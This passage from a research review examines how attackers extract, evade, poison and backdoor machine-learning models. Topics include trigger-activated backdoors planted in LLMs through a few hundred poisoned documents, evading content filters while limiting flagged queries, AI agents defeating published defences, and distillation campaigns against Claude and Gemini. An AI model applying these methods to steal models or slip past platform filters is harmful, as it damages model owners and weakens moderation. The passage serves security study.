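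The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor's success.

This changes what can be concluded about poisoning from the survey by Grosse and colleagues. A company that takes just 1 per cent of its training data from public sources could still be exposed, because 1 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model is 2.6 billion, more than 6,000 times as many as the poisoned documents contained. Percentages remain more informative for small datasets. If the lesion company had 10,000 training photographs, 250 of them would be 2.5 per cent. The experiments covered only language models, so they do not show whether 250 photographs would be enough to plant a backdoor.

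The result also has limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues tried a second simple backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean data gradually weakened it. The number may also not always be constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed.

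Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a language model into a helpful assistant. Evidence from other kinds of poisoning is mixed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used comments planted in public discussions to make models favour one entity over another. After instruction tuning, about 40 per cent of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15 per cent remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model that hardly ever worked after initial training but succeeded in 20 to 24 per cent of tests after later stages. Those figures count the best of 32 attempts and come from a single training run. The attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of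 the data, about 240 times as many tokens as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

For large language models, then, a threat model should state how many documents an attacker could place in the training data, and for what purpose. A generative model would not have helped the attacker in Souly and colleagues' experiments, because the attack used random gibberish, which is easy to produce without one. The attacker's difficulty is getting 250 documents into the text a developer collects. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be far more than the attack needs.

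## How well generated data replaces real data

An attacker gains little from a generator if surrogates trained on its output are much worse than surrogates trained on real data. To measure the difference, researchers have to train both kinds with the same number of queries to the same target. The few studies that do this suggest that the difference depends on the subject, how many images the attacker generates, and what real data the attacker could have used instead.

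### Everyday objects

In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion, which is available through online services, to attack image classifiers. Before querying the target, their attacker generates 200,000 images with prompts such as "a photo of a church" and trains a surrogate on them, using the class names as labels. The attacker then submits a small sample to the target, each image once, and adjusts the surrogate to match the target's hard labels.

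On CIFAR-10, the target was 93.9 per cent accurate and the surrogate reached 81.5 per cent after 5,000 queries. Five earlier data-free methods reached at most 12.6 per cent with the same number of queries, which is little better than guessing. But the new surrogate was already 80.6 per cent accurate before the attacker sent any queries, so the first 5,000 added less than one percentage point, and 200,000 added about seven. Queries helped more on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The target was 79.9 per cent accurate there, and 150,000 queries raised the surrogate's accuracy from 45.5 to 60.5 per cent.

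The type of output mattered more than the number of queries. With confidence vectors, the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 88.8 per cent after 5,000 queries, slightly more than with 200,000 hard labels.

*Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a surrogate on real images for comparison, which Shi and colleagues did not do. It used a similar CIFAR-10 target, the same types of network and the same budget of 5,000 hard labels. The surrogate trained on the target's own training images reached 76.7 per cent, while the one trained on the best generated images from *Stealix* reached 49.6 per cent.

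The surrogate built by Zhuang and colleagues scored far below the 81.5 per cent that Shi and colleagues reached, probably because it was trained only on images submitted to the target. When Shi and colleagues left out the initial training on 200,000 images, their surrogate fell to 47.9 per cent. A generated image is therefore much less useful than a real one, but the attacker can make as many as they like. On CIFAR-10, 200,000 generated images and no queries produced a better classifier than 5,000 real images labelled by the target.

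Such a classifier might satisfy a thief, but an attacker on reconnaissance needs to know how well it imitates the target. In *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, Hondru and Ionescu (2023) measured this by scoring surrogates on their agreement with the target. Their attacker generates 5,000 images per class but submits only some of them, favouring typical ones. The attacker then labels each remaining image based on the five submitted images most similar to it, as measured by the surrogate.

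On CIFAR-10, fidelity was 54.1 per cent with 64 queries per class and 75.4 per cent with 4,096. For comparison, Hondru and Ionescu trained surrogates on generated images labelled only by their prompts, which requires no queries. These scored 10.7 per cent with 64 images per class and 52.7 per cent with 4,096. Using the lower score as the baseline would overstate the value of the queries, because an attacker who sends none can still use thousands of images. Compared with the higher score, 64 queries per class added only 1.4 percentage points, while 4,096 added almost 23.

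The benefit of the larger budget may also be overstated. With up to 16 images per class, the surrogates trained without queries scored below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so something seems to have weakened them.

Hondru and Ionescu also compared generated images with real ones from CIFAR-100, which a realistic attacker could download. With Stable Diffusion, the real images gave better surrogates between 32 and 1,024 queries per class, and the generated images did better at 2,048 or more. With another generator, GLIDE, the generated images gave better surrogates at every query budget tested. Generated images may therefore be as good as the public data an attacker would otherwise use, even if they are a poor substitute for the target's own data.

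GLIDE's images also resembled CIFAR-10 more closely, judging by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To calculate this, researchers pass both sets of images through a standard network and compare the resulting features:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, r stands for real and g for generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values mean a closer match. GLIDE scored 35.8 and Stable Diffusion 47.5, so the generator with the closer match also gave the better surrogate, although two generators are too few to establish a rule.

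### When the class name is a poor description

EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, has a class called "Residential". If an attacker asks a generator for a photo of a residential area, it will probably draw houses seen from the street. The generator may be able to draw a satellite view, but the prompt doesn't specify one.

Zhuang and colleagues designed Stealix for this situation. Their attacker doesn't use the class names but needs one real image of each class. For each class, the attack works as follows:

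1. Search for a prompt that matches the real image, using a model that scores how well text and images fit together.
2. Generate ten images from the prompt, submit them to the target, and record the share that it assigns to the intended class (the prompt consistency).
3. Combine the real image with one generated image that the target accepted and one that it rejected. Search for a prompt that fits the first two but not the third.
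4. Keep the image combinations whose prompts scored best, mix them, replace some images at random, and repeat until the query budget runs out.

In one test, the real image for the class "person" also showed a large dog. The first prompt produced images of dogs, and the target rejected them all. With one of these as the rejected image, the next prompt produced only images that the target classified as people.

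The table gives the surrogates' accuracy in per cent after at most 500 hard-label queries per class. In the last column, the attacker submitted real images from a different dataset.

| Task | Target | Target's training images | Stealix | Class-name prompts | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 93.8 | 76.7 | 49.6 | 27.4 | 24.4 |
| PASCAL photographs | 82.7 | 34.6 | 40.0 | 24.0 | 22.3 |
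| DomainNet photographs and drawings | 83.9 | 74.6 | 48.4 | 31.9 | 39.3 |
| EuroSAT satellite images | 98.2 | 95.6 | 65.9 | 51.2 | 40.1 |
| Benign or tumour tissue | 91.2 | 76.3 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 50.0 |
| Diabetic eye disease, five grades | 61.7 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 56.1 | 56.1 |

Stealix beat class-name prompts on every task, but it beat the target's training data only on PASCAL, which has about 73 training images per class. There the attacker could generate more images than the target's owner had collected. On DomainNet, class-name prompts did worse than images from CIFAR-10, perhaps because the prompts asked for photographs, while DomainNet also contains sketches, paintings and clip art.

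Zhuang and colleagues gave a language model the class name and the real satellite image and asked it to write a prompt. For "Residential", the model wrote "an aerial view of a residential area", but the target assigned only 8.8 per cent of the resulting images to that class, compared with 71 per cent for Stealix. A surrogate trained on images from such prompts reached 55.2 per cent on EuroSAT, closing only about a quarter of the gap between the results with class names and with Stealix.

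A generator may also fail to produce the subject at all. Zhuang and colleagues attacked a widely downloaded classifier that detects sexual images, whose training data is not public. Stable Diffusion did not produce such images when prompted with class names, and the surrogate's accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. With Stealix, the surrogate reached 73 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the target. The test set had only 200 images, so the margin of error is about six percentage points, but the result suggests that better prompts can partly compensate when a generator does not readily produce a subject.

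The medical results are much weaker. On the tissue images, Stealix was only 12 percentage points more accurate than guessing and barely more accurate than using class names. The eye-disease test is weak evidence about generated images because everyday photographs from CIFAR-10 did nearly as well as the target's training data. Zhuang and colleagues also found that Stable Diffusion had trouble generating anything that resembled a retina.

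### Large images and the value of a few real ones

*Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024) argues that data-free extraction becomes impractical when the target expects large images. Larger images require more queries, and the attacker's generator may collapse, producing nearly the same image every time. The paper tests five data-free methods against classifiers for bird species and indoor scenes, first without real images and then with 10,000 related ones.

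| Per method | No real images | 10,000 real images |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1.6 to 5.8 million | 0.35 to 1.5 million |
| Accuracy on birds (per cent) | 48.7 to 51.5 | 51.5 to 55.6 |
| Accuracy on indoor scenes (per cent) | 51.8 to 56.3 | 58.7 to 61.2 |
| Collapses in ten runs | 1 to 4 | 0 to 2 |

Zhuang and colleagues report an even worse result for DFME, one of the five methods. With confidence vectors and 2 million queries per class, it reached 87.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 6.6 per cent on the larger PASCAL images. Rounding pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 76.4 per cent, because rounding can erase the tiny changes DFME uses to estimate gradients.

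The objection about image size applies to generators that the attacker trains from scratch. A pretrained generator can already produce large images, so it doesn't need the target's answers to learn how. Shi and colleagues attacked a classifier for ten ImageNet classes, using images of 256 by 256 pixels, and reached 70 per cent accuracy with 1,000 hard labels, compared with the target's 92.3 per cent. Image size may still matter for a pretrained generator if the classes differ only in fine detail, as bird species do, but this test didn't cover that case.

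Zhao and colleagues' other point, that a few real images help a lot, is better supported. Their method extracts more information from each image. It divides the image into regions of similar neighbouring pixels, changes one colour channel of one region at a time, and records how the target's output responds. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel image separately would take 150,528 queries, but using regions of 900 pixels reduces this to about 170 per image. Against the bird classifier, the method produced a surrogate with 67.5 per cent fidelity from 20,000 real images, compared with 58.4 per cent for the next-best method with the same number. At 170 queries per image, however, the attacker would need 3.4 million queries, so the method reduces the need for data by using more queries.

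Stealix shows how useful even one real image per class can be. On EuroSAT, the surrogate reached 51.2 per cent with class-name prompts. It reached 60.1 per cent when Zhuang and colleagues derived the prompts from one satellite image per class, without using the target's answers to improve them, and 65.9 per cent with the full method. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the real image. The class-name attacker also had the image, but used it at a setting that leaves little trace of it in the result. On CIFAR-10, where the names describe the classes well, most of the improvement came from the target's answers.

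A threat model therefore needs more categories than "has data" and "has no data". A rival of the lesion company might have no dataset, but it could easily find one photograph of each diagnosis in a textbook.

### Altered images that transfer

For transferred evasion, the attacker needs a surrogate that can be fooled in the same ways as the target, which isn't quite the same as an accurate one. Shi and colleagues trained surrogates with 150,000 queries and used them to alter CIFAR-10 images by at most 8 steps on a pixel's 255-step scale. The best attack fooled the target 70.8 per cent of the time with hard labels, compared with 55.4 per cent for the best earlier method, and 98.7 per cent of the time with confidence vectors. The abstract gives only the 98.7 per cent figure, next to a claim that the method uses a hundredth of the usual query budget, but every method had the same budget in the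 evasion tests.

Some results are odd. One attack made the target choose a particular wrong class 66.9 per cent of the time and any wrong class 66.8 per cent of the time, although forcing a particular class should be harder. The two tests used slightly different sets of starting images, but this seems unlikely to explain why the rates are almost equal.

Evasion success also peaked early in the initial training on generated images, then declined even as the surrogate became more accurate. Pei and colleagues had found with another method that a very inaccurate surrogate can still be useful for evasion. So poor generated images may hurt evasion less than theft. But there is little evidence on real data. Two older methods that use real data succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time, but the comparison doesn't match the amount of real data to the 200,000 generated images.

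### Membership inference without a reference dataset

A hospital that can't share patient records may train a generator on them and publish synthetic records instead. An attacker may then want to know whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. To find out, the attacker usually trains shadow generators with and without that record, which requires other patients' records from a similar population. Hospitals rarely publish such records.

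In *Synthetic is all you need*, Guepin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) removed this requirement by using synthetic records in place of real ones. They considered an attacker who can query the hospital's generator, one who has only the published synthetic data, and a theoretical case that shows the best an attacker could do with synthetic data alone. The attacks still succeeded on two real datasets and with two types of generator.

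These experiments support the new-threat view less than they seem to. The generator is the target model, which was trained on the hospital's private records, so the attacker's replacement data derives from those records. A general-purpose model has not been trained on them. The synthetic data may also contain traces of the record the attacker is asking about, which would make shadow generators trained with that record harder to distinguish from those trained without it.

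If the hospital publishes nothing, an attacker might use population statistics, such as the share of patients with each diagnosis. When Shokri and colleagues generated shopping records from such statistics, one feature at a time, their attack wrongly labeled far more non-members as members than it did with real records.

Drawing each feature independently loses the relationships between features. Suppose that half of all patients have diabetes and that exactly those patients take a certain drug. Half of the generated records would show only one of the two. A language model might avoid such mistakes because its training text covers diabetes, but its records may not match how often rarer conditions occur together in one hospital's patients.

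Generated images may cause a similar problem for membership inference against image classifiers. Zhuang and colleagues estimated how much of the target data's variety the generated images covered. On CIFAR-10, images from Stealix scored 0.76 out of 1 and images from class-name prompts scored 0.40. On EuroSAT, the scores were 0.49 and 0.29. Shadow models trained on the less varied images would give the attacker little idea of how a target treats unusual records. Ye and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit this concern, but their measurements are inconsistent, so it is hard to be sure.

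### What inversion scores measure

Inversion attacks are usually scored by the share of reconstructions that the target model assigns to the correct class, but a high score doesn't show that anything leaked. Zhuang and colleagues weren't trying to reconstruct anything, yet on CIFAR-10 the target assigned nearly 100 per cent of the images from their best prompts to the correct class. That would beat the 67.1 per cent reached by Ye and colleagues' baseline attacker, who had the training set.

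In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, prompts with higher acceptance rates tended to produce images closer to the target's training data, as measured by the target's internal features. The rank correlation between acceptance and distance ranged from −0.63 to −0.88 across four datasets. But images can be typical of a class without covering its variety. On CIFAR-10, the target accepted images generated from class names about as often as Stealix images, yet the surrogate trained on the class-name images was much worse.

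Checking the reconstructions with a second classifier would only partly help. It would catch images that exploit a quirk of the target model, unless the second classifier shares that quirk, as often happens in evasion attacks. It would still accept a generic image of a melanoma that resembled no patient's photograph.

A stricter test would mix the original photograph with 99 others from the same class and count a reconstruction as successful only if it is closer to the original than to any of the others. A generic image would pass about 1 per cent of the time. Researchers should also test an attacker who has the generator and the class names but never sees the target's outputs, because only the improvement over that attacker reflects leaked information. The only weak baseline in Ye and colleagues' experiments used random pixels instead.

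### Where generated data should work

A simple inequality shows why the match between generated and real data matters. Let P be the distribution of the target's real inputs and Q that of the generated ones. For any surrogate,

(1 − fidelity on P) ≤ (1 − fidelity on Q) + TV(P, Q)

where TV is the total variation distance. It limits how far P and Q can differ on the probability of any event, including the event that surrogate and target disagree. If the surrogate agrees with the target on 95 per cent of generated images and the distance is 0.1, it must agree on at least 85 per cent of real ones.

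The guarantee is usually too weak to be useful, since generated and real images often differ in ways that make the distance close to one. Many of these differences don't affect classification. Hondru and Ionescu generated faces for a classifier of facial expressions, and these matched real faces very poorly, with an FID of 173.5 compared with 30.6 for their food pictures. Even so, the generated faces produced better surrogates than real ImageNet photographs did. The generator has to reproduce the features that the target uses to tell the classes apart.

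How well generated data replaces real data depends first on whether the generator learned the subject, and then on whether the attacker can write a prompt that produces it. Frogs meet both conditions. The generator seems to have learned satellite images, but they seem hard to prompt for, since changing the prompt improved the results so much. It seems not to have learned retinas, in which case no prompt would help.

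A surrogate can perform well on a class as a whole but fail on a rare subgroup, and the average score hides this. Suppose the lesion surrogate agrees with the target on 90 per cent of ordinary photographs but only 50 per cent of melanomas without pigment, which make up 2 per cent of cases. Its overall fidelity is still 89.2 per cent, so a thief might not notice the problem until a patient with such a melanoma is misdiagnosed.

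The evidence is strongest for images of everyday objects and much weaker for medical images. Ye and colleagues' surrogate for skin cancer did well, but so did one trained on random pixels, and their tissue surrogates did only a little better than guessing. For text, they tested news items and film reviews, which are both common on the internet. Radiology reports or insurance claims would be a better test of specialist language, particularly if they used one organisation's abbreviations.

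None of these studies attacked a classifier for industrial sensors. A text-to-image model can't directly produce a pump's vibration readings, and a class name such as "fault 17" would give a generator no useful information. An attacker could ask a language model to write a program that simulates the pump, but the simulation would need details of the machine. Tabular records are easier to generate in the right format, but the attacks on tabular data described here used data from the target or real population statistics, not records invented by a general-purpose model.

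One experiment could fill most of these gaps. Researchers would train a target on private data and give five attackers the same pretrained surrogate. Four attackers would have the same query budget but different data: held-out records from the same source as the training data, public records from the same field, generated records, or generated records plus one real example per class. The fifth would have generated records but no queries. The public records might be images from a foreign clinic, sensor readings from a similar machine made by another manufacturer, or another company's text reports.

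The researchers would have to report fidelity for each important subgroup as well as overall, which could be the most expensive part of the work. To estimate a fidelity of 80 per cent to within five percentage points, they would need about 250 examples from a subgroup. If that subgroup made up 1 per cent of cases, they would have to collect about 25,000 cases to get enough examples.

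## Whether data, queries or expertise limits the attacker

A generator spares the attacker the cost of collecting data, so how much it matters depends on what else the attack costs.

### What an attack costs

An attacker has to obtain inputs, pay for queries, run computers, and either have the necessary skills or hire someone who does. The owner may also catch them. A simple account adds these costs together:

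C = D + p·Q + K + w·h + r·L

D is the cost of the inputs, p the price of a query, Q the number of queries and K the cost of computing. A specialist works for h hours at an hourly wage w. The owner catches the attacker with probability r, and the attacker then loses L, for instance through a closed account or a lawsuit. The attack is worthwhile if its value to the attacker, V, is greater than C.

Replacing real inputs with generated ones lowers D but may raise the other costs. The generator needs computing time, someone has to write and test the prompts, and poorer inputs may require more queries. With Δ for the change in each quantity, the total falls only if

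saving on D > p·ΔQ + ΔK + w·Δh + Δ(r·L)

If the other costs stay the same, the attacker can save at most what the real inputs would have cost, so one who spends a tenth of the total budget on data can save at most a tenth of it.

To matter, a saving also has to change the attacker's decision. Suppose an attack is worth $10,000. If generated inputs reduce its cost from $12,000 to $8,000, it becomes worthwhile, but if it already cost $6,000, the attacker would have gone ahead anyway. The effect is largest when the attacker couldn't have obtained real data at any price, because the attack then wouldn't happen without the generator. If the target accepts fewer queries than the attack needs, even free data doesn't help.

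Someone who copies a model may lose little if caught. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the law currently protects models as trade secrets, so owners have no legal way to protect their ownership once a model has leaked. The main deterrent may then be the loss of the attacker's account.

### Pricing the attack on CIFAR-10

Ye and colleagues give enough detail to estimate most of what their attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier required. For each of the ten classes, they generated 250 images and added 6,000 noisy versions, which makes 62,500 queries in total. An attacker who already had the standard CIFAR-10 training set could have submitted all 50,000 of its images and sent fewer queries. The attack probably used more than 62,500 queries, because that count leaves out the noisy images that crossed the decision boundary and any trial runs to tune the noise.

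The skin-cancer attack took about 11,000 queries, which is also more than the 9,000 images in the target's training set. The attack on film reviews took about 2,200, less than a tenth of the 25,000 training reviews. Generated data can therefore either reduce or increase the number of queries, depending on how many noisy copies the attacker adds.

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 17 to 24 per cent of practitioners reported allowing as many queries as the CIFAR-10 attack needs. The query limit stops the attack on everyone else's models, whatever the data costs.

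Ye and colleagues report that generating the 2,500 images took about ten hours, or roughly 14 seconds each. Adding noise to 3,000 samples took about ten minutes, and filtering took two minutes. At these rates, the whole dataset would take about 14 hours. The image generator was free, and the researchers paid $20 a month for a language model, which the attack on images may not have needed.

These figures leave out labour, the cost of training the surrogate, and query fees, which Ye and colleagues didn't have to pay because they attacked their own models. Query prices differ between services, so the table uses two assumed prices. A cheap general-purpose classification service might charge $1 per 1,000 images, while $1 per image might be closer to the price of a specialist diagnosis. The table also includes figures for the attack without the noisy versions.

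| | With noisy versions | Without noisy versions |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 62,500 | 2,500 |
| Fees at $1 per 1,000 images | $62.50 | $2.50 |
| Fees at $1 per image | $62,500 | $2,500 |
| Surrogate's accuracy (per cent) | 80.6 | 67.2 |

Query fees exceed the $20 subscription at any price above 32 cents per 1,000 images. At the lower price in the table, this hardly matters because the subscription and fees total less than $100. At the higher price, the noisy versions add $60,000 in fees and raise the surrogate's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, which works out to about $4,500 per point. Many attackers would settle for the less accurate surrogate or look for another method.

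Leaving out the noisy versions cuts the number of queries by a factor of 25, but it would expose at most another 7.4 per cent of the surveyed models, those with limits between 1,000 and 100,000 queries.

An attacker may save more by replacing queries with generated images. Shi and colleagues' surrogate reached the same 80.6 per cent with 200,000 generated images, before they queried the target. Generating that many at 14 seconds each would take one machine about 33 days, but the attacker would pay no query fees and leave no trace in the target's logs. An attacker doing reconnaissance would still have to pay for queries.

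### When some queries cost more than others

Researchers commonly measure the efficiency of an extraction attack by its number of queries, as Oliynyk and colleagues note. Work on evasion does the same, and Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is misleading for systems that filter out harmful material. A social network may not react if someone uploads a thousand holiday photographs, but it may suspend an account after a few images that its filter classifies as pornographic. They call these flagged queries and give them a separate cost:

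cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one.

Debenedetti and colleagues examined evasion attacks in which the attacker sees only hard labels. The target flagged at least half of the queries in every attack. RayS, the most efficient, needed 328 queries for a typical ImageNet picture, and the target flagged 244 of them.

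The attacks attract so many flags because they repeatedly test where the decision boundary lies. Suppose the boundary could be at any of 10,000 points between a harmless image and a forbidden one. An attacker who halves the range with each query finds it in about 14 queries, but the filter flags around half of them. An attacker who starts at the harmless end and moves one point at a time may need thousands of queries, but the filter flags only the last. The paper's title refers to a puzzle with the same structure, in which the solver must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

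They modified several attacks along these lines and tried one, RayS, on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original version needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The modified attack is worse by the usual measure, the total number of queries, but on these figures it is better for the attacker if a flagged query counts at least about twice as much as an unflagged one.

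On real platforms, a flag probably costs far more than that. Facebook's published rules impose a one-day restriction after seven violations, while users can put 1,000 photographs in a single album. From these rules and similar ones at Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. They call this an educated guess, since platforms reveal little about their filters, and it assumes that setting up new accounts is the attacker's main expense. An attacker who abandoned each account after seven flags would need 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the modified one. These account numbers are hypothetical, because the detector the researchers tested charged the same for every image and didn't punish anyone for submitting forbidden ones.

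Avoiding flags can also require too many queries. For attacks that limit the overall size of an alteration instead of the change to any one pixel, the modified versions sent 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total as the originals, and the best of them reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that such attacks would be practical against a real platform.

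The lesion service has no forbidden class, because "melanoma" is an ordinary answer. Someone copying it mainly has to avoid sending enough queries to attract attention. A filter is harder to copy, because the surrogate needs examples of what the filter blocks. If the attacker submitted 500 such images and the filter flagged all of them, the attacker would need 72 accounts at seven flags per account. A generator might make the images easier to obtain, but submitting them would be just as risky.

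A generator can reduce both the attacker's risk of being caught and the cost of data if the attacker uses generated inputs to train the surrogate without querying the filter, then mounts a transfer attack. Debenedetti and colleagues describe transfer attacks as perfectly stealthy, although they succeed less often than attacks that adapt to the target's answers.

Generated images could also make the attack harder, if the owner looks for them. Ye and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to pick out their synthetic data, and it recognised about half. At that rate, a service that screened all 62,500 inputs would flag more than 31,000. But Ye and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o mistook real inputs for synthetic ones, and a clinic would complain if the service rejected genuine photographs.

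### How much of the expert's work agents can do

Skilled labour may be the largest cost for an attacker who pays for it. Since 2025, several groups have measured how much of this labour AI agents can replace. An agent here is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could defeat published defences against adversarial examples. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from research papers and 24 tidier ones from a course for people learning to test defences. For each, the agent received the defence's source code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within a fixed limit. The agent succeeded if the defended model's accuracy fell below half its original value.

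In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, the best agent on research code defeated 21 per cent of the defences. A different agent did best on the course exercises, defeating 75 per cent of the defences there but only 13 per cent of those in research code. In the later published version, Claude Opus 4 defeated 30 per cent of the research defences and 79 per cent of the exercises, while a combination of several agents defeated 37 per cent and 87 per cent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may do considerably better.

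Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. For 20 of the 51 research implementations, the best agent in the first version couldn't get the defended model into a form it could work with. No agent defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. Human experts face similar problems. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with published code but could reproduce the defences from only 46 of them, and they gave up on most of the others after a few hours.

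Each attempt by the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees, depending on the model. At $0.51 per attempt and a 13 per cent success rate, each research defence defeated cost about $4. A specialist could easily charge more for a few minutes' work. However, the agents had full access to the defence, which few outsiders would have. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a success in the benchmark doesn't prove that a defence is broken, because they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings for it.

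In *AttackPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested an agent in a situation closer to an ordinary customer's. The agent had only black-box access to 20 image classifiers, which the researchers had trained and put behind a web interface. It attempted membership inference, model extraction, reconstruction of training images and, where possible, inference of sensitive attributes such as gender. The researchers built the agent so that companies and auditors without specialist knowledge could test their own services.

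The agent, running on GPT-4o, completed every attack in all its runs. A general-purpose research agent with the same resources had a completion rate of 26.3 per cent. A run took about 17 minutes and cost $0.63 on average. The agent's membership inference was 82.2 per cent accurate, compared with 83.2 per cent for a human expert. Its surrogate models were slightly more accurate than the expert's, at 52.0 per cent compared with 49.2 per cent.

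The comparison makes the agent look more capable than it was. The expert used an existing toolkit with its default settings and didn't adapt them to each target, as a specialist normally would. Wu and colleagues had also given the agent working scripts for every attack, so it mainly had to choose data, a model architecture and settings, and then run them. The surrogates were poor in any case, with only about half of their answers correct.

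The agent also didn't have to find any data, because Wu and colleagues gave it the second half of each dataset from which they had built the targets. Real data from the same source is the best kind an attacker could hope for. The experiment therefore shows how easy an attack can become when the attacker has data but little expertise, while Ye and colleagues studied the reverse.

Choosing the data well also takes expertise. An earlier version of the agent chose datasets, architectures and settings at random, and its surrogate for a celebrity-photograph classifier was 20.5 per cent accurate. The full version reached 51.8 per cent on the same target. Well-chosen images can also partly make up for a small query budget. When Wu and colleagues limited the agent to 3,000 queries, selecting the most informative images raised the surrogate's accuracy on the celebrity photographs from 34.8 to 42.0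 per cent, but raised it by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10.

These agents applied known methods, but others have begun to develop new ones. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents wrote algorithms for attacking language models, and that these algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents had full access to the models' parameters, and they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.

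### Cheaper data compared with cheaper expertise

Whether an attacker gains more from a generator or from an agent depends on what the data would otherwise cost. Suppose that copying the lesion classifier takes a specialist 80 hours at $75 an hour. An agent reduces this to eight hours of supervision, and its fees are negligible. Real photographs are free to download in one case and cost $20,000 in the other, while generating them costs $20. The table leaves out query fees, which would be the same in each case if the number of queries didn't change.

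| | Photographs free to download | Photographs cost $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist with real photographs | $6,000 | $26,000 |
| Specialist with generated photographs | $6,020 | $6,020 |
| Agent with real photographs | $600 | $20,600 |
| Agent with generated photographs | $620 | $620 |

The agent saves the attacker $5,400 whatever the photographs cost. The generator saves nothing if the photographs are free and almost $20,000 if they are expensive. Using both saves the most, which could make an attack worthwhile for people who had neither data nor skills.

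These wages, hours and prices are assumptions, and so is the idea that all four attacks work equally well. The results for generated medical images were weak, so the attacker might save $20,000 but end up with a useless surrogate. The agents' results are also an unreliable guide, because Wu and colleagues' agent relied on ready-made scripts and real data, and neither they nor Carlini and colleagues tested an agent that had to generate its own training images.

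Automation probably makes more kinds of attack easier than generated inputs do. Every attack takes some skill, but evasion often needs no training data and many extraction attacks can use public images. Automation could also make generated inputs more useful, since an agent could write the prompts, discard bad images and tune the noise. Generated inputs help attackers more than automation does against a narrower group of targets, such as a classifier of cracked windscreens.

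Neither development removes a limit on queries. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested language models that tried to manipulate agents based on other language models, across 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded in at most 1 per cent of contests when only the first round counted, and in 7.9 to 16.8 per cent when they had 15 rounds to learn from the agents' responses. Three different attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best one alone, but needed three times as many contests. Agents that handle outside text differ from image classifiers, so these rates don't apply to the lesion service. But although skill was very easy to obtain in these contests, the attackers' success still depended heavily on how many attempts they had.

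## What attackers have done with generated inputs

Some attackers send far more queries than most published threat models allow. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's language model, Claude, between May and July 2026. That is more than seven times DFME's 20 million queries. Anthropic says these people used thousands of fraudulent accounts and trained Alibaba's own models on Claude's answers.

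In campaigns like this, the attacker may use a language model to write the questions, and the target model writes the answers. Only the questions correspond to the generated photographs in an attack on the lesion service. A real case is therefore evidence about generated inputs only if the attacker didn't have enough data and used a generator to produce it.

### Copying language models through their public interfaces

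Developers call this kind of copying a distillation attack. Companies routinely use knowledge distillation on their own models, but most developers' terms forbid competitors from distilling the developer's models. The attacker has only black-box access and usually can't see the full reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Providers hide or summarise these traces partly because they make good training material.

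In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre on technology and security, said that nobody can steal a whole model through distillation, but that it lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training. Distillation is therefore extraction in a looser sense than in the laboratory studies. Anthropic reports the number of exchanges, but not how closely the resulting models agree with Claude.

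All three leading US developers reported such attempts in February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces. It attributes such attempts to unnamed companies and researchers around the world. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had written code to collect outputs from US models and hidden where their requests came from. The News reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about this.

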